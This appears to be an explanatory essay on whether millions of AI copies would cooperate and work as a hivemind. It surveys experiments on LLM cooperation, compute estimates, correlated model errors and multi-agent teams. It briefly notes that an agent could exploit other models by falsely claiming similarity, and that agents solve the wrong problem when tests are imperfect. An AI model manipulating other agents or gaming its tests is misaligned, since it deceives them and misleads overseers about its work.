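In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that exact copies of an AI agent would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Copies in a hivemind would rarely have the same instructions. For example, one negotiating for a hospital and another for its supplier have identical weights but opposite instructions. Even copies with the same instructions can diverge after reading different documents, or if one of them has read a malicious message.

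Kundu and colleagues calculated how alike two players must be for cooperating to be the better choice. They suppose that when one player switches from defecting to cooperating, the other follows with probability b and otherwise keeps defecting. Switching then gives an expected 2b points, while continuing to defect gives 1, so switching is better when b is above 1/2. This threshold is lower than the 3/4 above because in that case a player who failed to match did the opposite, which makes defecting more tempting.

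The general guarantee of good coordination weakens as a group grows, so it is weaker for a million nearly identical copies than for two. In a symmetric game with n players whose similarity is b, a stable outcome falls short of the best outcome that treats all players equally by at most 1 − b^(n−1) times the range of possible payoffs. With b = 0.99, that limit is 1% of the range for two players but 63% for a hundred. These are worst-case figures, and many games need much less similarity for good coordination.

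### What the experiments found

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs above, and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to its own, and took ten samples at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

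| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from none to always, becoming complete between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% of games at 80% similarity, then fell to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, with a slow rise |

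GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally and defected even at 100% similarity. The models that cooperated used superrational arguments more often in their written reasoning as similarity rose, and mostly showed no concern for the two players' joint welfare. They appear to have cooperated because they expected to gain by it, not because they cared about a copy. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, although the theoretical threshold for three players is again 1/2.

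Gemini and Claude responded to the similarity score even when told that it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such meaningless scores, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An agent might therefore be able to exploit others just by claiming to be similar to them.

Language models seem to cooperate based on similar decisions rather than identity. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents which plan optimally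 settle into stable cooperation. Their explanation assumes that an agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about what a similar partner will do. Kundu and colleagues note that these agents could infer similarity from earlier interactions, which may be why they cooperated when the models in one-off games did not.

Telling AI models that they were playing against themselves did not consistently make them cooperate more in one set of experiments. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put in a common pool, which grows by 60% before the players divide it equally. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by holding back. In the first study, two different models played each other, and the researchers sometimes told each of them,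 falsely, that it was playing itself. This claim lowered average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both models had instructions to put collective welfare first, but raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both had instructions to be selfish. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, most of the effects shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction.

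Long and Teplica then had four actual copies of the same model play together with the same instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to about 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves. But copies of Llama 4 Maverick that had received only the rules contributed almost nothing by the end, whether or not they knew they were playing themselves. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in this study were statistically significant, and the models are now old. Still, the Llama result clearly shows that identical minds with identical instructions can fail to cooperate.

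How well copies cooperate depends heavily on which mind someone copies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models across 38 games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote during such a task, and attributes the weaker performers' failures to deliberate bargaining rather than misunderstanding.

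There is also some support for Hanson's faith in contracts. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares ways of getting six models to cooperate, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). Without any help, the models scored 0.07. Repeated play raised this to 0.59, and contracts that let players pay one another based on their actions raised it to 0.80. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity scores based on real behaviour mostly produced cooperation between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on how they measured similarity, while scores based on answers to very hard exam questions produced almost none. The two studies are only roughly comparable, but similarity at its best worked about as well as contracts, though much less reliably.

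These games test whether agents will give something up for one another. Copies that want the same thing still have to coordinate their actions, which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested separately in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and paired each person with another person and each model with a copy of itself. Partners could not communicate. When the goal was to give the same answer, copies of a model succeeded 72% of the time and people 31%. When the goal was to give different answers, copies still gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference.

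Copies are very good at making the same choice and rather bad at making different ones. A hivemind would need to do both, since a thousand researchers who all pick the same experiment duplicate each other's work. A coordinator could fix much of this by assigning tasks, but this would bring back some of the management that copying was supposed to avoid.

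## How much would a million copies add?

Claims about millions of copies rest on a short calculation. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long. Let N be the number of weights a model uses for each token. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training takes about 6N operations a token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. If a developer trains a model on D tokens over T seconds, the chips must perform 6ND/T operations a second. Running the finished model, the same chips could produce

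(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens a second

The number of copies a developer can run on its training chips doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. If the developer trains the model on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same chips can then generate about 10 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million copies at 10 tokens a second each, a little faster than most estimates of human thought.

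### What the sum leaves out

Chips are usually less efficient when running a model than when training it, but the calculation assumes they are equally efficient. To produce each token, chips must fetch the weights and stored data about all the earlier text from memory, and they often spend longer fetching than calculating. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their maximum speed.

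Memory also sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, and each running instance needs a few dozen. The training chips could therefore hold about a thousand sets of weights. Each set can work on many separate tasks at once, as long as there is memory for each task's text, so the number of copies could be more than a thousand.

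Long reasoning reduces the count more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. To keep pace with one person, it would have to produce 28 to 280 tokens a second instead of 10. On such tasks, 10 million tokens a second would match only about 36,000 to 360,000 people.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would raise the number of copies or leave it unchanged. It takes a lot of computing that D does not include. If the developer bought extra chips for it, those chips could run extra copies afterwards. If the developer used the same chips for longer, the number would stay the same.

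### Published estimates

*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares three earlier estimates. The researcher Tom Davidson calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expected the equivalent of perhaps 100 million people once AI reached human level, and Amodei expected millions of copies by about 2027. The post also shows that the count depends heavily on how a worker is defined. Its four human benchmarks range from 1.2 tokens a second, a typing speed, to 13.3, Davidson's generous allowance for writing, speaking and thinking together.

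Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's chips in late 2025 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converted that output into the equivalent number of people working eight-hour days.

| Method | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| Tokens compared with the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Tokens needed for software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
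| Operations compared with those of a human brain | 100,000 |

These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced seven million employees. *Compute as People* provides a cross-check by estimating that half an hour on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, equals about an hour of expert work on tasks that models can solve. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 480,000 such chips, which at that rate would equal 2.9 million workers on eight-hour days.

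OpenAI's spending on compute roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If its capacity doubled again over the following year, Epoch AI's estimate would rise to about 14 million workers by late 2026. A second method gives a similar range. *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest training run of 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations a second for 100 days. If each token still takes as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and a worker needs as many tokens as in the software tasks, those chips could run between 700,000 and 40 million workers. The lower part of that range is more likely, since newer models may need more compute per token and chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026, but it allows each worker about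 100 tokens a second.

A million copies is therefore a plausible number for one leading company today, but the company would have to take the chips from something else. AI companies use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments, according to a guess in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* A company that ran copies on all its training chips would have none left to train the next model.

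### Work that has to happen in order

Some tasks have to wait for others, and extra workers can't shorten the wait. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers can divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 5%, the factor can never exceed 20. The first 20 workers make the job about 10 times faster, a thousand make it 19.6 times faster, and the remaining 999,000 add almost nothing.

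Faster copies would shorten the sequential work that consists of thinking. Suppose that is half of it, and the other half is waiting for cells to grow. Copies that think ten times as fast as people could finish the whole job about 36 times faster, but even infinitely fast copies could finish it at most 40 times faster. Amdahl's law limits the speedup of a single job, so a million copies could still work on a million unrelated jobs at once without delaying any of them.

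### Duplicated research

Each added researcher may contribute less than the last, even when none of the work has to be done in sequence. Two teams may make the same discovery, and a large field may have more people than good projects. Economists often model this by assuming that research output in a given period is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output, but with an exponent of 0.5, a million copies produce only a thousand times as much as one.

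| Exponent | A million researchers compared with one | A million compared with a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 32,000 times | 180 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 250 times | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 16 times | 4 times |

The last column applies to a laboratory that already employs a thousand researchers. At an exponent of 0.5, adding a million copies would make it 32 times as productive.

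The evidence for any particular exponent is weak. The long-run growth data behind the returns parameter can't establish it, because progress could be slow if researchers duplicate one another's work or if ideas are getting harder to find. To separate these effects, economists need to see what happens when the number of researchers changes but the state of knowledge doesn't. They have compared companies' research spending with their patents, and in 1993 Samuel Kortum noted that published estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. But patents differ enormously in value, and one company's figures don't show when a rival has done the same work.

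Evidence from laboratories is more favourable. The Scientist's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* describes an analysis of 400 British laboratories in which the number of papers rose linearly with the number of members. When the researchers took citations and the standing of the journals into account, the benefit of extra members levelled off, and they put the ideal size at 10 to 15 people. This is weak evidence about a million workers, and the pattern may arise because better laboratories attract more people.

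Very low exponents are hard to believe for groups of ordinary size. At 0.4, a thousand researchers would achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast. But the exponent may change as a group grows, and no one has seen a million researchers work on a single problem. Dwarkesh argues that a larger population produces ideas faster, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and historical data going back thousands of years. The people in those populations had different skills and experiences, though, and copies may add much less variety.

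If duplication is a serious problem, a company should prefer fewer, faster copies. If the exponent is 0.5, then 100,000 copies running ten times as fast would get about three times as much done as a million at normal speed, using the same number of tokens.

### The same mistake a million times

Copies may also work on the same question and pool their answers. The classic argument for doing this is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are two options, everyone has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and people judge independently. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time, and a majority of a million is practically never wrong.

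Copies of a model are not independent. Suppose n voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always go wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of voters by comparing how much the average vote varies. For the correlated group, the variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent voters it is p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

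m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ from below. At ρ = 0.2, ten voters count as 3.6 independent voters, and a million count as five. Under a common model of such voters, described in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a million voters who are each right 60% of the time, with ρ = 0.2, reach a correct majority only about 67% of the time. If they were independent, their majority would almost always be correct.

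The formula matters when an organisation relies on second opinions, such as when copies review one another's code or vote on a diagnosis. It doesn't apply to copies that do different work. A million copies completing a million tax returns do the work of a million, not five, although they may make the same mistake on every return.

### Measurements of shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether different models make different mistakes. They used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The average was 60% in the 71-model set, where choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42%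 in the 349-model set, where it would give 13%.

Models can easily share more errors than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may account for some of this, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But if the pattern is mostly real, a second model's answer becomes less independent of the first's as models improve.

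*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent voters, and no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

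The sentences were often ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people had not necessarily made a mistake. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 voters. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as four to six, so people share errors too, though less than the models do.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of data with 32 models and again got the equivalent of about two votes. But when they instead measured how widely the models' errors were spread around the full range of human opinion, the 32 models counted as between four and six and a half people.

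All these panels mixed different models. Exact copies given identical information should give answers at least as similar. In *Unanimously Bullish*, the answers from three separate calls to language models for trading advice had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. At that correlation, a million calls would be equivalent to 1.04.

### Getting stuck in the same place

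Voting doesn't help much when nobody has a good answer yet. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about groups that search for an answer together. Each member improves the current solution until they get stuck, and then another member takes over. Hong and Page assumed that no one could always find the best solution alone, but that any worse solution could be improved by some kind of problem solver. They showed that, if the population is large enough, a large group chosen at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers. The top performers in such a population are nearly all of one kind, so they get stuck in the same places.

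The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this result was close to trivial. The random group becomes so large that it contains every kind of problem solver, and by assumption such a group can't get stuck. The group of "best" members is in effect many clones of one person. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a diverse team will beat a team of able people who also differ from one another.

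Thompson's criticism seems right about human teams, but a hivemind really would consist of clones. A million copies trying the same approach can't get past an obstacle that stops one copy. The theorem still doesn't show that a more varied group would succeed, because in real research there may be no one who can take the next step.

Copies are not perfect clones in this sense, because models usually generate text partly at random. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety this produces. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They then used software to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

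For 79% of the requests, a single model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from one family wrote exactly the same motto. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver. ("Hivemind" in the title refers to this sameness, not to cooperation.)

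Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that those scores exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request resemble each other even if their ideas differ, but Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains.

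They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 more recent models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the many rarer comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. They point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Other work partly fills this gap. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. In coordination tests by Ballestero and colleagues, people were also much better than copies at avoiding each other's answers.

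Rare answers matter more with a million copies than with ten. If one copy in a thousand has an unusual idea, about a thousand of the million will have it. A majority vote would still reject it, so the group benefits only if someone can recognise that the idea is good.

### Can copies be made to differ?

Supporters of the hivemind picture can reply that copies don't have to stay alike. A company could give them different instructions, memories and tools, or train some of them further for particular jobs. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of variety, in models and in personas. Teams of up to 16 agents voted on the answers to seven sets of questions. Some teams used one model and others mixed three. In some teams, each agent also had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

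| Team | Best accuracy at any size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Three models, no personas | 71.5% | 4 |
| Three models, different personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Varying only the personas, which is the only variety in the test that exact copies could have, added half a percentage point. Mixing models helped much more, but perhaps partly because the mixed teams always had access to the best of the three models, while the first two rows average over all three. The models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, so the result may not hold for leading models.

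Giving copies different information may help more than giving them different personas. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had one model classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings, using three different forms of input. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were made by neither of the other two. The three methods were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The gain is small, but it came from a single set of weights. Copies that had spent months on different jobs would have much more varied information than those three inputs provided.

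Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Kohli found that rewording the question left the correlation almost unchanged, and that asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. But all nine models received the same new wording, so the study doesn't show what would happen if each model had its own. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase may have been due to chance.

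Choosing different models can work better, but it means not simply copying the single best mind. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them, all ranked in the top six, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This increased the variety of the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. To choose well, they needed questions with known answers, which a company working on an unsolved problem would not have.

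Tools can also reduce shared error by bringing in evidence that doesn't come from the weights. If every copy misremembers a solvent's boiling point, measuring it with a thermometer will correct them all. None of these experiments tested this effect or varied the agents' long-term memories, though tools and differing memories are probably the most promising ways to add variety to a group of copies.

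### When one success is enough

A majority vote can miss the right answer even when a member of the group has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable way to check answers would have let the group reach that figure.

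In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. Suppose each attempt at a proof has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. One copy will almost certainly fail, but a million copies will produce about ten correct proofs on average, and the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000. Shared mistakes do less harm here, because a wrong proof doesn't pass the checker however many copies believe it. But if there is a 50% chance that the proof needs an idea none of the copies will ever think of, a million attempts can't raise the chance of success above 50%.

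Most research has no such checker, so a laboratory of copies would have to judge for themselves which lines of research to pursue, and a million copies might do that only about as well as five.

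## How well do teams of AI agents work together today?

In most teams of AI agents, a lead agent divides the task into parts and starts other agents, often copies of the same model, to work on those parts at the same time. Each agent has its own context, the text that a model can take into account while it works. When one of the other agents finishes its part, it sends back a written report or leaves its results in a file, and the lead agent combines the results.

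Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a team that answers questions by searching the web. The lead agent first saves its plan, because it may lose the plan once its context exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five other agents and gives each an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. These agents search in parallel and report only what seems important. The lead agent can then order more searches, and a final agent adds the citations.

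Getting the agents to divide the work sensibly took some effort. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question. When the topic was the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 car industry crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The search agents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them until the whole batch had finished.

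Such a team has nothing like the merged memory of a hivemind. Of the methods Dwarkesh suggested for pooling what copies learn, these teams use only the simplest, written summaries. An agent working alone has its whole history available, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They suggest that models might avoid much of this loss by sharing their internal activity directly, but the teams they tested exchanged ordinary text.

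### One agent or several?

A team of AI agents built by Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 leading several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

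The team also did much more work. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In a separate web search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. Separate contexts do help here, because they let a team read more text than a single agent could fit in its own context.

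Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by giving single agents and teams the same total token budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked work, some debated as equals, and some did both. In the rest, the agents worked in isolation and a program simply joined their answers. The table gives the results for two of these arrangements, averaged over the models.

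| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a coordinated team | Change with isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 0 | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so an 81% gain in finance means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Agents that debated as equals did better than a single agent at web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The average change across all tasks and team types was −0.3%.

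Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation and a third considers the effect on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used tokens the team needed for thinking.

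These messages multiply quickly. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a coordinated team 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with discussion 44. Kim and colleagues concluded that, on a fixed computing budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. The largest team they tried had nine agents, so the study can't show what a well-designed hierarchy of thousands would do. A fixed budget is the right test for a company deciding how to use the chips it already has, but a harsh one for the hivemind picture, in which each new copy comes with its own chips.

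Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on the software and command-line tasks. They call the rule their most robust finding, but only one part of it held up clearly in their strictest statistical check: teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The penalty for adding agents to such tasks was less certain. Debate was also an exception to the rule, since it improved results on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time.

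### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular software frameworks for running agent teams. They often found little gain over a single agent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes their collection of more than 1,600 annotated runs, in which they identified 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three classes, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives one breakdown of how common each was:

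- **Poor design (about 42%).** Roles were vague, or the team had no rule for when to stop.
- **Agents working at cross purposes (about 37%).** Information did not reach the agents that needed it, or they made conflicting assumptions.
- **Faulty checking (most of the rest).** The team accepted a wrong result, or the wrong agent ended the work too early.

Rewording the instructions was not enough to fix these failures, which needed deeper changes to how the teams worked. Most of them also happen in badly run companies. Making every agent a copy of the same model would prevent few of them, because agents with identical weights can still not know their roles or what the others have just discovered.

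Discussion can also make a team's results worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Most failures came from poor group decisions or a failure to correct errors, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared only after the agents had read one another's answers, and sometimes the group suppressed a correct minority. The sample contains no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often discussion does more harm than good. But it suggests that discussion can make agents whose errors are already correlated even more alike.

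Newer models have changed which tasks are worth giving to a team. If the 45% rule is roughly right, a better model can do more tasks by itself, and teams become useful for harder ones. AI Beat (May 2026) described a Google DeepMind system in which several agents pursue different lines of work on a mathematical problem while others review the results. On a test of very hard problems, the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% by itself and the team scored 48%. AI Beat attributes the gain to the way the system organises the work, but some of it may again have come from extra computing, since the model by itself answered directly.

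Small teams still seem to be best for some kinds of work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total rose. Token use is a measure of cost, though, and a company might pay more to finish sooner.

### A compiler written by sixteen copies

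In February 2026, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a much longer project. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The team had no lead agent. Each copy worked on its own version of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second one choose another. Every session started with an empty context, so the agents kept notes on their progress and failed approaches. A few had special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or maintaining the documentation. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler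 at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

The agents made progress easily while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes. As a result, 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler. Different agents now found different faults and could work in parallel again.

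Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with none. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and new features often broke old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who thought the compiler looked like "a competent textbook implementation" of the sort a strong undergraduate team might write. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, and warned that agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are not nearly perfect.

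### A proof about class groups

Ten months later, a team of agents produced new mathematics. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, but this is not true in some larger number systems. An object called the class group measures how far a system is from having this property. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. One prediction was that, across a family of systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the average number of elements that give 1 when raised to the fifth power should be exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for the third power in 1971, but for the fifth they could not even show that the average was finite.

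On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted what it says is a proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of agents called Cogentic, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, found it using an internal version of Gemini 4. DeepMind says that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the main theorem, but it did not release the code for that check with the papers.

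The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains how Cogentic works in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). In each round, a coordinator divides the problem into several directions, and separate agents try to prove something in each. One group of reviewers then examines each draft on its own. Another compares the drafts to find shared blind spots, which is a direct attempt to deal with correlated errors. All the reviewers assume that each step is wrong and each citation false until strictly proven otherwise. If a failed draft contains a sound intermediate result, the team rechecks it and records it in a permanent ledger, along with the approaches that led nowhere. The coordinator may not guess the answer or favour any approach.

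The agents first greatly improved the best known bound, then showed that the average was finite, and finally proved that it was exactly 2. Pagano and colleagues had pushed them to find the exact value. According to 新智元, Pagano grasped the central idea only after the agents had completed the proof. He then turned it into a method for every odd prime and gave the method to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove a further result about class groups, which fills a second paper.

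The case shows that a team can do research at the highest level over many rounds and build on its own earlier results. It doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed, because neither account compares Cogentic with a single copy of Gemini 4 given the same amount of computing. Other teams have had similar successes with weaker models. Google (2026) announced in August that teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, which they also proved in Lean.

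### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has also used teams of copies to do experimental research on AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies, which shared findings and code through a forum, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

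Without different starting directions, the copies soon settled on a few similar ideas. Nine copies that each began with a different research direction improved faster and reached a higher score. The winning method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. But when the researchers tried another of the best methods on one of Anthropic's production models, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

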